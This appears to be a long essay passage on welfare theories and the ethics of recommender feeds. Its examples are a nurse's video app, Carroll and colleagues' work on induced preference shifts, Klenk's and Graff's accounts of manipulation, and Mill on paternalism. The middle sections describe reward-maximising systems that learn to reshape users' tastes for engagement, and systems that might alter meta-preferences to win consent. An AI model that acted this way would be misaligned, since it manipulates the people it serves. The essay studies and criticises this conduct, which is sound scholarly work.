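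Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. In a passage quoted in the philosophy blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines a person, A, and a version of that person, A+, who has full information and reasons flawlessly about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual circumstances.

The nurse's A+ knows how the lost sleep will affect her next shift, and also how much she needed to laugh that morning. A+ would probably advise 20 minutes and then bed, though on a bad enough morning it might be 40. On this theory, a recommender system could help work out that advice, because the platform has records of many mornings like hers. If it also asked people how they felt the next day, its data could show effects of her habits that she doesn't know about.

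But it could not collect examples of an ideal adviser's advice, because there are no ideal advisers. Connie Rosati and David Sobel, whose objections Shemmer summarises, argue that there couldn't be one. To compare all the lives open to someone, the adviser would have to experience each from the inside, and having some points of view rules out having others.

Shemmer's own worry, which matters more to an engineer, is that A+ and the nurse differ so much that A+ needs some standard for turning A+'s own wishes into good advice for her. An adviser who likes fine wine should presumably consider that the nurse would not enjoy it enough to justify the price, but doing so already relies on an idea of what is good for her. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would not solve this, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's welfare, which is what the theory was meant to define. A company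 would have the same problem if it told a language model to advise the nurse as her wisest self would and gave it no other standard. The advice would depend on whatever standard the model had picked up in training.

Objective list theories avoid the circle by naming the goods directly. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and enjoying sadistic pleasure. One argument for such a list is that fully informed people might want very odd things. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who most wants to count blades of grass, and a consistent desire theorist has to accept that a life spent counting grass may be best for that person.

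On an objective-list theory, what the nurse watched may matter more than how long she watched. Ninety minutes of learning Spanish might be better for her than twenty minutes of enjoying strangers' humiliation. The system would need labels for the goods each video offers and evidence that viewers get them, such as tests of whether they remember any Spanish. It would also need weights for comparing one good with another, and those weights can't be derived from viewing data.

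Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. On this theory, the nurse's feed should offer a good documentary that she would like and leave out one she would watch only from a sense of duty. Accepting an objective list also doesn't justify imposing it on people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold a highly élitist view of welfare and still reject all paternalism.

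### Wanting little because little was on offer

An example in the same encyclopedia concerns an orphan who began training as a monk at a very early age. He could leave the monastery to work as a cook or gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He might have been better off in one of them. Information might help him, but it may not help someone who has stopped wanting what he can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call desires that have adjusted to the available options adaptive preferences. Because these preferences are easy to satisfy, people who have them can seem contented even when they are deprived.

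Choices that people never had are a particular problem for a system that learns from past behaviour, because that behaviour contains no record of them. Suppose the app used to carry only dreary Spanish lessons. It showed the nurse 20 of them and she opened one, so the model puts her chance of opening a lesson at 5%, against 40% for a quarrel. Then a brilliant teacher joins. The nurse would open half of this teacher's lessons, but the model still scores them at about 5%. The feed doesn't show them to her, so the model gets no evidence that would correct its estimate.

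Engineers can correct the system's mistake about the nurse by showing some items at random, but that won't correct her mistake about herself. If the dreary lessons convinced her that she is no good at languages, she will scroll past the brilliant teacher too, and the system will conclude that she isn't interested. A survey may not reveal the problem either, since someone who expects little from an app can be satisfied with it.

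An ideal adviser would notice what she was missing, and on an objective list theory it could be a loss whatever she felt. It is harder to explain what went wrong using a theory based on her actual desires. But a designer who overrides preferences for being adaptive can also make mistakes, because someone who gave up on Spanish too early behaves much like someone who tried it and found better things to do. These problems can arise even if the app had no part in forming her low expectations. If the feed itself changes her preferences, there is also the question of whether changing them wrongs her.

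### Ranking choices without a theory of the good

Given these disputes, a platform might prefer to avoid theories of the good altogether. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely only on what people choose, and accept that their choices sometimes conflict. They separate a person's options from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, which may affect behaviour but should not matter to someone judging the outcome. Examples are the time of the choice and the prominence of a default. Their central definition is roughly this:

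x is unambiguously chosen over y if, under every condition that counts, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule doesn't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, even when behaviour is erratic. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

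Suppose the nurse's session could last 20, 90 or 180 minutes, and researchers know which length she would choose before her shift and which she would choose at minute 20.

| Options | Choice before the shift | Choice at minute 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 90 minutes | 20 | 90 | None |
| 20 or 180 minutes | 20 | 20 | 20 is better |
| 90 or 180 minutes | 90 | 90 | 90 is better |

If she also never picks 180 minutes when all three options are available, the feed should not keep her for three hours. The 70 minutes in dispute remain undecided. Her earlier choice may be the better guide because she made it away from temptation, or people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from afar. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this. If she is asked in advance which choice should count, her answer is just another choice made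 at a distance. The two-minds model avoids this problem because it assumes that the reflective self is right.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to step in front of a car. The app could test for a similar mistake by asking the nurse at minute 40 how long she has been watching. If she guesses 15 minutes, she kept watching because she thought she was keeping to her plan, so an analyst can discard that choice and go by the earlier one. If she answers "forty minutes" and keeps watching, the two choices still conflict. Her regret the next day would justify discarding the choice to keep watching only if she regretted having missed or misunderstood something at the time.

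This is a modest theory, and a platform could gather much of the data by offering the same choice at different times, with and without autoplay. But it still requires some value judgements. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that someone has to decide which conditions are ancillary, and that preferences can't settle this. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line differently, and consider it an advantage that their method shows exactly where analysts disagree.

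### Richer models of what people value

Edelman and colleagues would rather change what the system represents. A preference ordering records that someone ranked one thing above another, but not why. A user looking for connection and a user who can't stop scrolling may leave the same record. A wish for meaningful connection then becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, a count of daily active users in the company, and quarterly revenue in the market, losing more detail at each step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences do not adequately represent human values. Edelman and colleagues don't think a written list of principles is enough either, because a word like "helpful" does not settle what to do in a new situation.

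One proposal is "thick models of value", which have enough structure to separate values from impulses, fads and social pressure. One version builds on work such as *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), which treats a value as a policy of attention, or roughly what someone looks for when making a choice that matters to them. To count as a value, the policy must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else.

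Edelman and colleagues describe how Klingefjord and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who starts by citing the Bible may find on reflection that they care about whether she can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and these judgements form a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

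In a similar interview, the nurse might first say that she wants to relax. If asked what she notices on mornings when this goes well, she might say that she has stopped thinking about the ward and is laughing with people instead of at them. A system could rank videos by those criteria, and meeting them would be a reason to let the session end.

Someone still has to write the model and decide whether relaxing is part of living well for the nurse or just a means of getting to sleep. If it is only a means, it doesn't count as a value, although it may be the whole reason she opened the app. The interviewer could also give her ideas she didn't already have, a danger that Edelman and colleagues themselves see in methods based on free text.

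They reply that a thick model constrains only the form of values, much as grammar constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. They add that preference-based methods also depend on a theory of value, because someone has to pick which of endless possible comparisons to ask about. The second point is a good one, since it means that every method depends on someone's choices. The comparison with grammar is less convincing, because classing relaxation as a means or an end could change what the nurse sees.

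There is also little evidence so far that such models improve anyone's feed. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and the 89% figure is about the fairness of a procedure for guiding a chatbot. The experiment that let X users weight nineteen values comes closer to a working system, but the values came from a psychologist's theory.

### When the theories disagree

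Practitioners have tended to start with a list of values without settling on a theory of welfare. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis by academics and by staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, focuses on what operators of large recommender systems can do now or soon. A list is a sensible start, but it doesn't settle what to do when the values or the evidence conflict. For example, if a streaming service recommends what its customers say they want and more of them cancel, it may have failed them, or it may have helped them watch less television.

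One cautious policy is to act only where the theories agree. Desire theories that count every passing wish will rarely agree with the others, because they favour whatever the nurse wants to watch next, however dull it turns out to be. None of the other theories gives the feed a reason to include the 20 dull minutes, which she neither enjoyed nor wanted on reflection, assuming that she learned nothing from them. Telling her the time at minute 20 is almost as safe as leaving them out. A hedonist could object only that it might interrupt her enjoyment for a moment, and it helps her act on her plan or knowingly abandon it. The main disagreement is about the 50 enjoyable minutes after her planned bedtime.

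When a recommendation's effect on welfare is uncertain or likely to be negative, Uğurel and Yabe propose that the system either abstain and let the user choose unprompted, or prefer options less likely to leave the user worse off. Their proposal concerns suggestions about where to go and how to get there, which people can decide without an app. Abstaining is harder to define for a feed. The closest equivalent may be to turn off autoplay at minute 20, so that the nurse has to press a button to see another clip. That leaves the decision to her, but the company has still chosen what happens if she does nothing, and more people will probably stop at a blank screen than if the next clip were already playing.

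## Is a user wronged when a feed shapes what they want and do?

A platform that has decided what is good for its users still has a problem, because what its feed shows them can change what they want. Such a change is called a preference shift.

Suppose an app shows a new user ten videos in a row, each on topic A or topic B. She values a video on A at 0.6 and one on B at 0.5, but once she has seen two videos on B, she values every further one at 0.9. Assume her engagement matches these values exactly, so the app measures them without error.

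| What the app shows | Value as she goes along | Value by her original tastes | Value by her new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten videos on A | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ten videos on B | 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |

An app that always picked the best next video would never leave A, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. One that maximised total engagement would choose B for any session of three or more videos (at three, B brings 1.9 and A 1.8). By her original tastes, though, the ten videos on B are worth less than ten on A.

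### Why software would do this without anyone intending it

Many recommender systems predict only how a user will respond to the next item. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe a growing trend towards maximising long-run engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. A system trained this way tries different choices, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that were followed by high rewards.

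Some users will happen to get two videos on B early on. Their engagement then rises, and training makes the system show B early to more people like them. No engineer has to decide to change anyone's tastes, and the system needs no concept of taste. In training, a user's tastes are one more part of the environment that affects the reward, like the time of day.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why one taste can bring more engagement than another. There may be more content to satisfy that taste, or people who feel strongly about a topic may engage more than people with a mild interest. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system can predict people better once it has made them more predictable.

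The incentive is fairly general. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about a simplified world where a person has one of two sets of tastes and the system can permanently switch them from the first to the second. A system that maximises reward over a long enough period will make the switch if the average reward per step afterwards is higher than the best average without it. In the example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.6, and three steps are long enough.

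A short horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and removes the incentive for some others, but it also keeps the system from accounting for the long-run harm of the influence that remains. A misleading headline, for example, brings a click now and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

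It is much less clear how often real platforms shift people's tastes in this way. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured it, and the demonstrations that Ashton and Franklin cite are simulations. Studies of real people have found parts of the process, such as the habit effect in Allcott and colleagues' experiment and the slightly colder feelings towards political opponents in the Twitter audit. But the audit measured immediate reactions, so it can't show a lasting change, and neither study tested whether a system had learned to change people because doing so raised engagement.

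Usage records can't show whether a feed has changed what a user wants, either. If the share of B videos that she opens rises from 50% to 90%, the system may have learned which ones suit her, her tastes may have changed for unrelated reasons, or the system may have changed them. A platform could find out by giving a random group of users a feed without B for some months and then comparing what they and other users choose from the same mixed selection.

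### Forecasting shifts and penalising them

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast these shifts before they release a system. The method has four steps.

1. Using records of what users saw and what they chose, engineers train a model to estimate a user's current preferences and predict the next choice from them. The records contain no preferences, so the engineers have to assume a rule that links preferences to choices.

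2. They let the new recommender system loose on this model. The system offers items, the model predicts a choice, the choice joins the user's history, and the cycle repeats. The result is a forecast of where people's tastes would go.

3. They compare the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is whatever change would happen under a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender system.

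4. They retrain the system on a reward that adds three scores for each item: its value by the user's current tastes, by the original tastes, and by the tastes that the random feed would have produced.

Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, with these results:

| System | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
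| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by driving users' tastes towards the same narrow range. Judged by their original tastes, what they now watched had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalty worked almost as well when the system trained only on the model learned from past records, as a real system would have to. However, the researchers built the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like that.

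The ten videos show two weaknesses in the method. First, with equal weights the penalised system could still choose B. Even if a random feed would have left her tastes unchanged, A scores 6.0 three times, or 18.0, while B scores 8.2 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 18.2. To prevent this, someone would have to decide that her original tastes deserve more weight. Second, a random feed isn't neutral. It would show her B about half the time, so after about four videos she would probably have seen two on B, and the method would count the same shift in her tastes as natural.

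### Which tastes should judge the change?

Better forecasts would not remove the need for such decisions. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues suppose that designers already know exactly how each choice would change a person, and they still find no satisfactory goal for the system. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best by every set of tastes that the person could come to have. The ten videos are a case of this, since A is best by the original tastes and B by the new ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, which would deal with the example as follows:

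| How the system rates what it shows her | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By the tastes she has at the time | B (8.2 against 6.0) | Rewards shifts that make her easier to engage |
| By the tastes she ends up with | B (9.0 against 6.0) | Ignores what she wanted before |
| By the tastes she started with | A (6.0 against 5.0) | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
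| By the tastes she would have had without the system | A, if they would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| By her current tastes, but without altering how they would have developed | A, on the same assumption | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| By her current tastes, one item at a time | A | Still falls for clickbait |
| By one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose |
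| By every set of tastes, none of which may rate the result worse than having no system | Depends on what she would do without it | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last goal themselves. If she would otherwise have a blank screen, which is worth nothing, both A and B pass the test. If she would otherwise have watched ten videos on A somewhere else, B fails, because by her original tastes it is worth 5.0 and the videos on A are worth 6.0.

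Going by the tastes a person started with can go wrong, though it may seem the safest policy. Carroll and colleagues show how with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him on until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. It then keeps urging him on, because it serves only his original ambition.

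The numbers also can't show whether a shift is good. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who values his first conspiracy video at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values every later one at 100. A system that maximizes the total will convert him if it has at least three steps, and most people would object. But they also show that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same structure, such as one where the user is educated by moving from celebrity gossip to chess.

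Ashton and Franklin argue that these methods leave out the user's own opinion of the change. They use the term meta-preferences for preferences about one's own preferences, including one's future tastes. These are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their tastes change. They are usually glad to acquire tastes through learning and experience, and less glad if somebody else engineers the change without permission. A penalty on every unusual shift would therefore protect Bob, but it would also stop a cookery app from helping someone to like mushrooms.

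Ashton and Franklin propose that a platform ask users before changing their preferences. Film classification already works a little like this, because a warning about a film's contents lets viewers avoid reactions they don't want. But to ask a useful question, a platform has to predict the change, so it would need forecasts like those in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper. Ashton and Franklin also warn that a system could first change people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer, and then get their sincere permission for other changes. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but nobody knows how hard it would be for a feed to change them.

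Even an honest answer given in advance may not settle the question. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change the values she used to decide. A new taste in videos is a far smaller change, but the user who turns down B also doesn't know what it is like to love it.

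Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives a person's past, present and future selves each some weight in the decision. If the user's original tastes have weight w and her new ones 1 − w, ten videos on B are worth 5w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 4w. That is more than the 6 points for A when w is less than 0.75. Pettigrew also thinks it is rational to consult the experience of people like oneself, as Brown (2025) notes in *Recommended Selves*, and a platform has plenty of records of people who took up B.

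But Pettigrew asks how people should choose for themselves. Here a company chooses for the user, and the self who approves of B exists only because the company showed her B. If her approval were enough, a company could justify almost any change to her by changing her until she approved of it. Whether the company has wronged her must therefore depend partly on how it changed her.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

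Friends, teachers and advertisers also change what people want. Anyone who argues that a feed's influence is wrong has to explain how it differs from theirs, or accept that those people sometimes do wrong in the same way.

The most common charge is manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried. One of their examples is a leaked document in which Facebook said it could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use such knowledge to reach them at a weak moment without their suspecting it. Facebook denied using the information to target advertisements.

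This definition excludes a teacher who explains what is good about a poem, and a friend who says "come to the concert, you'll like the band". It covers a friend who arranges a seemingly chance meeting with someone he hopes you will marry. It excludes an ordinary poster, because everyone can see that it is an advertisement, but covers an advertisement that software has timed to a person's low mood, because the timing that makes it effective is hidden. The user who comes to love B knows that an app picks her videos, but she probably doesn't know that its choices have changed her tastes.

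Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation is often done openly. A father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York keeps saying that her parents will be sick with fear, and she gives in out of guilt even though his tactic is obvious. Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, and begins to doubt her decision not to have children even though she knows exactly how the targeting works. If manipulation had to be hidden, an influence would stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it. Klenk objects that this requirement would make the wrong depend on how alert the victim is, and would encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating manipulators. It would also mean that disclosure fully solves the problem, but Zaire's case suggests that it doesn't.

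Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative when two things are true:

- Someone aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers the term "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

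A ranking formula built on engagement fits this description closely. It scores a video by the chance that the user will watch, with no extra credit for showing her why chess is worth her time rather than hooking her with a row between two players. But the description also fits much that nobody minds. It may fit a teacher who hands out stickers for finished homework, though not one who explains a proof. Parents often get small children to do things without giving reasons, and most advertising jingles give none. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a morally neutral term. Parents may manipulate permissibly, so a feed that manipulates its users in this sense has not necessarily wronged them. Showing that it has requires a further argument about what the influence does to them.

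### Graff's case for a different charge

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes that argument without relying on the charge of manipulation, because manipulation seems to require an intention and Graff can't find one. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully managed to be good evidence of them. Each employee may honestly deny having intended or even foreseen an effect that the company as a whole could have foreseen. The claim that the algorithm itself intends something is even more controversial.

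Some definitions of manipulation require less intention than others. On Klenk's account, it may be enough that a company aims to keep people watching and doesn't care whether its method shows them a reason to. Companies are fairly open about wanting to keep people watching. They can also learn from their own tests what their ranking does to people, as X did when it traced ragebait to the weight on predicted replies. A company that learned this and changed nothing could still deny wanting angry users, but it could not plausibly deny being indifferent to how it kept them watching.

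Another response is to define manipulation without reference to the manipulator's state of mind. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking for influence that is non-accidental. Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff discusses, test for this by asking whether the behaviour that influences someone occurs partly because it tends to have that effect. Graff illustrates the test with Alice, who uses a fictional platform called Sharely. She sees photo after photo of her friends at parties, begins to feel that her life is dull, and then gets an advertisement for concert tickets. Sharely's algorithm has learned that this sequence sells tickets to people like her in the evening, so the sequence meets the test for manipulation. If her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert at the same moment, her mood may sway her just as much, but he isn't manipulating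 her because he would have asked her anyway.

Graff thinks the test is broadly right but hard to apply, because it is often impossible to explain why a deep neural network produced a given feed. This objection seems too strong. To learn whether a pattern exists because it sells tickets, a company can retrain the system without the reward for advertisement clicks and see whether the pattern goes away. It doesn't need to explain any particular feed to do this.

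Graff replaces the charge of manipulation with one closer to negligence. On this account, influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them, whatever it intended. Graff then sets out two conditions for an autonomous life, both of which people can meet to varying degrees.

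The first condition is that people can act for good reasons. Someone who goes to a dentist to stop a toothache has a good reason to go, unless the dentist is unqualified and can't treat it. Feeds undermine this condition when they present false news as true or exploit irrational fears. They may also weaken the abilities people need to recognise reasons, such as concentration.

The second is that people's decisions fit together with their commitments and plans. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. She may well have had a good reason to go to a concert instead, but the feed made that reason vivid, and it will offer her others like it whenever she logs in after work. Missing one evening of French does not harm her autonomy. But if it happens most weeks, the way she spends her evenings is no longer her own doing, and she may come to doubt that she cares about languages at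 all.

Graff tests this with the example of a friend who describes starving children in vivid detail to persuade you to give to famine relief. Usually there is nothing wrong with that. It is more questionable if you had decided after long thought to give your limited money to the World Wildlife Fund, and had told your friend so. A considerate friend would save such appeals for what really matters, whereas an algorithm that maximises clicks will use any mood that brings a click. It can also detect moods from scrolling and cursor movements that a friend would never notice.

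Teachers do well on the test when they leave pupils better at recognising reasons and carrying out plans, even if they interrupt a few of those plans. Advertisers do worse, since a billboard can make people feel that their lives are dull, much as Sharely does. But a billboard shows everyone the same thing and can't detect who is feeling low. Graff treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so the difference between a billboard and a feed can be one of degree too.

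The argument is weaker in claiming that feeds *predictably* carry this risk. Graff compares them to asbestos, which it is wrong to expose people to even if we can't prove that it caused a particular cancer. But we know that asbestos is dangerous because researchers have measured its effects on large numbers of people. Graff describes the examples as illustrations and leaves a full review of the evidence to later work, and the research Graff cites on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive. So Graff identifies what would make a feed wrongful and gives good reasons to suspect that some feeds are, but we need measurements like the experiment with the feed without B to find out whether a particular platform wrongs its users.

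Graff's two conditions also explain why the same rise in engagement, from 0.5 to 0.9, can come from educating a user or corrupting her. If B is chess and she comes to see what is good about it, her new taste responds to reasons. If she wanted to take up something demanding, it also fits her plans. If B is a stream of quarrels that she watches because the app has learned when she is tired, her new taste meets neither condition.

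### Losing the habit of noticing

A feed could affect someone as a moral agent even if it leaves her plans intact, because it determines much of what she notices. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that paying attention well is a moral skill. They judge attention by what people attend to, how much, in what way and why. A swimmer should notice a child struggling in shallow water, and should not be too absorbed in her lap time to react quickly. It is better if the sight grips her than if she has to force herself to concentrate, and better if she looks because the child is in danger than because she is the babysitter and fears a lawsuit.

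People learn this skill by practice. Children stare at someone in a wheelchair until other people's reactions teach them how to look with respect. Tools can also make skills fade, as when drivers who rely on Google Maps struggle to find their way without it. Schuster and Lazar worry that feeds weaken attention in a similar way. A system that maximises engagement will show you clickbait before your depressed friend's post about her divorce if you are more likely to click on the clickbait. It may also put her post first because you enjoy the drama.

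They also argue that a feed with perfect priorities would not remove the problem. Suppose it always showed you your friend's posts when she needed you. If you would forget her as soon as her posts stopped appearing, you are not attending to her because you care, and at some point you are no longer really her friend. This differs from using the feed to keep up with a friend you care about, because then you would notice if her posts stopped.

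Like a feed, a friend or a calendar can draw your attention to things you might otherwise miss, such as a birthday. The concern is whether you would manage without that help. Good teachers deliberately withdraw their help as a pupil improves, but a company that earns money from attention has little reason to do so. Few people rely on advertisers to help them notice what matters, because advertisers never offered to.

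The evidence that feeds cause this loss of skill is thin. Schuster and Lazar cite a 2009 study by Ophir and colleagues, which found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted. But that is a correlation, and easily distracted people may switch between media more. The study was also about using several media at once, not about recommender systems. Even if feeds do cause the loss, the depressed friend who goes without attention also has a complaint.

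### When a feed shows people something about themselves

Most of these arguments treat a feed's influence mainly as a danger, but Brown also describes a benefit. Brown's subject is authenticity, which has at least two parts. People are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, and when they understand themselves. Brown thinks feeds based on clicks and watch time often fail to help people act on those desires but can help them understand themselves.

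The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix was recommending more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She later realised that she was bisexual. Friends and parents can also show people things about themselves that introspection has missed, and Brown sees no reason why software couldn't. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people should make up their own minds about what they feel, not rely on statistics about similar people. Brown replies that the recommendations only raised a question, which House answered for herself.

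Her story also casts doubt on the assumption in the ten-video example that topic B was worth 0.5 to the user at the start. That number may only have been the user's guess about something she hardly knew. If so, the feed helped her discover her values rather than changing them, and a rule that protected her original tastes would have protected a mistake. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish this kind of discovery from a preference shift.

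Friends have an advantage over feeds because they can say why they recommend something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down contact with her relatives to stop it. In fact she sees the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. Nobody deceived her, and the feed may have predicted her clicks quite well, but she is now trying to get rid of a trait she never had.

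Giving people full control over their feeds would be an imperfect answer. If House's apps had played only what she asked for, she would probably never have found the playlist. Brown suggests a system could instead tell people which group's tastes theirs seem to resemble and ask whether they would like to see more of the same.

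## May a system recommend against what the user says they want?

A company may ask users what they want from its feed and still decide not to give it to them. A feed can depart from what users click on in three ways, and each needs a different defence, though people often call all three paternalistic.

The nurse with the video app asked for cooking videos but keeps opening videos of quarrels. Showing her more cooking is not paternalistic, even though it goes against her predicted clicks, because she asked for it. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as watching what they choose.

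Now suppose she asks for true-crime videos at bedtime, and the app leaves them out because it predicts that she will sleep badly. This is paternalism, because the app overrides her stated wish in order to benefit her.

Finally, suppose the nurse asks for every post from an account that publishes a local doctor's home address and urges people to go there. If the app withholds those posts, it does so to protect the doctor, so the objection that the nurse knows best what is good for herself is irrelevant. The company has to show that the posts are likely to harm someone and that withholding them would help.

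Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the nurse told the app in January to stop after 20 minutes even if she asked for more, and tonight she asks for more. Stopping follows one stated wish and overrides another, but it is much easier to defend than a limit set by the company because she agreed to it in advance. Or suppose a platform removes a creator's videos about an extreme diet. It may claim to be protecting other people from the creator, but if the viewers know the risks and want to watch, it is protecting them from their own choices.

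### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing (or omitting) something when three conditions hold:

- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The first party does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

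People have not consented to an interference they never find out about, so a feed can be paternalistic by silently leaving something out. The last condition excludes most of what feeds do, because a company that ranks posts for engagement is not acting for the user's good. The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply. Dworkin's clear cases include force, lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. Reporting "no results" when there are some is lying, but putting what the user asked for second instead of first barely interferes with her.

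Dworkin also distinguishes several views about when paternalism is justified. Suppose someone asks a video app for a course that promises to teach Spanish in a week.

| View | When it allows interference | What the app might do |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Only to make sure that the person is choosing knowingly and voluntarily | Check that she knows the course teaches only set phrases, then show it |
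| Hard | Sometimes even when she is | Withhold the course although she knows this |
| Weak (about means) | When the means she has chosen are likely to defeat her own ends | Offer a slower course instead, because she wants to become fluent |
| Strong (about ends) | Also when her ends are mistaken | Offer a maths course instead |

The first two views disagree about whether an outsider may override a voluntary choice, and the last two about what kind of mistake an outsider may correct. These questions are separate, so someone could hold, for example, that the app may correct a user's choice of means, but only until she understands the problem.

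### Mill's case for leaving people alone

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that only preventing harm to others can justify using legal force or the pressure of public opinion against a competent adult. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill excluded children from this rule.

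Mill gave several reasons for letting people choose how to live. When the public interferes in someone's private conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place", because it goes by its own tastes. People also differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. Mill compared this to buying a coat, which won't fit a man unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Choosing also develops people, because it takes observation, judgement and self-control, whereas someone who lets others choose for him needs only to imitate. And Mill thought a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

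Mill said he relied only on utility, in a broad sense, and not on abstract right. In an older article, Dworkin doubts that utility can support a nearly absolute ban on interfering with people for their own good, and he finds a second argument in Mill, that free choice is valuable in itself. If people should choose for themselves only because they know what is best for them, a recommender system that knew better would weaken the case for leaving them alone.

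Mill was writing about law and public opinion, and most of what a feed does is closer to advice, which he allowed. But in the last chapter of *On Liberty* he also considers milder measures. He thinks the law may require a warning label on poison, since any buyer would want to know what it is. But it should not always require a doctor's certificate, which would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He also objects to limiting the number of beer-houses to make drink harder to get, because this treats working people as children. A company that makes something hard to find for the user's own good is doing much the same.

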